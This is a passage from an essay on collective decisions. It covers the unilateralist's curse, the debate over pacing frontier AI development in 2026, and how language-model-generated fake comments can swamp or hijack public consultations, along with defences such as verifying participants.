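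Letting each dissenter act alone would be dangerous when one person's action affects everyone. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the member who thinks most highly of it decides whether it happens, so the group will act too often even when everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose an action would be harmful, and each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them does it is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If they needed six votes, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000, although shared mistakes would make it higher.

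The curse can affect cautious people as well as reckless ones. A country convinced that a climate disaster was approaching could spray particles into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun, and no other country could opt out of the effects. Giving every member a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten members has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

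A group can give a single dissenter smaller powers that carry less risk, such as the right to a written answer, an outside review or a short delay. On the ten-member panel, the lone expert could be allowed to order the half-load trial of the generator. She shouldn't be able to shut down the whole site by herself, particularly if a shutdown has its own dangers.

### Who is the minority on slowing AI?

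The dispute over the pace of AI development shows that it can be hard to tell which view is in the minority. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Fortune (2026), the statement says the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

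In September, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

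Among these four executives, Zuckerberg is outnumbered three to one. The employees who signed the statement are probably a minority at the leading companies, which employ many thousands, but those who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree with it. AI Safety Newsletter reports that an earlier open letter seeking a moratorium on superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories. That is a tiny share of the public, but a petition doesn't show how many people oppose it.

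The number of people who hold a view is also a poor measure of their power. President Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports a similar promise on September 29. That day, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Zuckerberg may be outnumbered among the four executives, but he is closer than Amodei to the president's position on a slowdown.

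A tool that sorted these people into supporters and opponents of caution would lose much of what they think. Zuckerberg doubts the need for a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed its own model over safety and security concerns. Someone could sign "Pacing the Frontier" because they think governments may one day need the ability to slow AI down, without wanting a slowdown now. An official who opposes a slowdown because a less careful country might take the lead also warns of a danger. A better tool would record each person's answers to separate questions: how dangerous the current pace is, whether a coordinated slowdown would work, and what new risks a slowdown would create. For each answer, it should show which group it is counting.

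Recording a majority in favor of slowing down wouldn't cause a slowdown either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Any leading developer can push the technology forward, so holding it back takes nearly all of them. The least worried developer therefore sets the pace. This is the unilateralist's curse if a slowdown is needed, but it also prevents a mistaken majority from imposing a slowdown that isn't.

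### Fabricated minorities

Tobacco companies had to find real scientists to express doubt, but a company or campaigner can now use a language model to invent thousands of doubters or worried residents in an afternoon.

People have faked public comments on a large scale without modern AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who wanted the opposite policy had submitted 7.7 million.

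Language models make the fakes harder to spot. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, describes using an early model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid program. These made up more than half of the comments the government received. When Weiss asked people to tell the fakes from real comments, they did no better than guessing. He then told the government and withdrew the comments.

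Tools that protect minorities are easier to exploit with fake participants than majority votes are. Suppose 10,000 real residents take part in a consultation that guarantees one of 20 statements to any group with a twentieth of the participants. An attacker needs 527 fake residents to claim a statement, compared with more than 10,000 to outvote everyone else. If the tool protects unusual comments even when only one person makes them, one fake resident is enough.

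Either side of a dispute could also use fake comments to bury a real warning without arguing against it. Suppose a consultation receives 100 unusual comments, including the engineer's, and officials have time to read all 100. If someone adds 9,900 invented ones and the officials pick 100 at random, the chance that they read hers falls to 1%.

Checking that each participant is a real person is more reliable than using software to detect AI-written text, which could flag the engineer's comment if she used a chatbot to improve it. The town could have an independent body confirm that participants live there, then publish their comments without names, so that people who fear retaliation can still speak. It could also limit the number of comments per person. This is less of a problem for a panel of ten invited experts, since the organizers already know who they are.

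Merging comments that make the same argument would also help, especially since fake comments from a single model may repeat a few ideas in different words. Moderators would need to merge them as carefully as they would on an argument map. They should also keep the number of verified supporters separate from the argument, so that a campaign can't make its position look popular by rewording it.

None of this stops a company from paying real residents to repeat its claims. The town can require people to say who is paying them, though some will lie. A claim that officials can check is safer to keep, because its value doesn't depend on who submitted it. For example, if someone anonymously reports that an old survey is in a particular filing cabinet, an official can look for it there.
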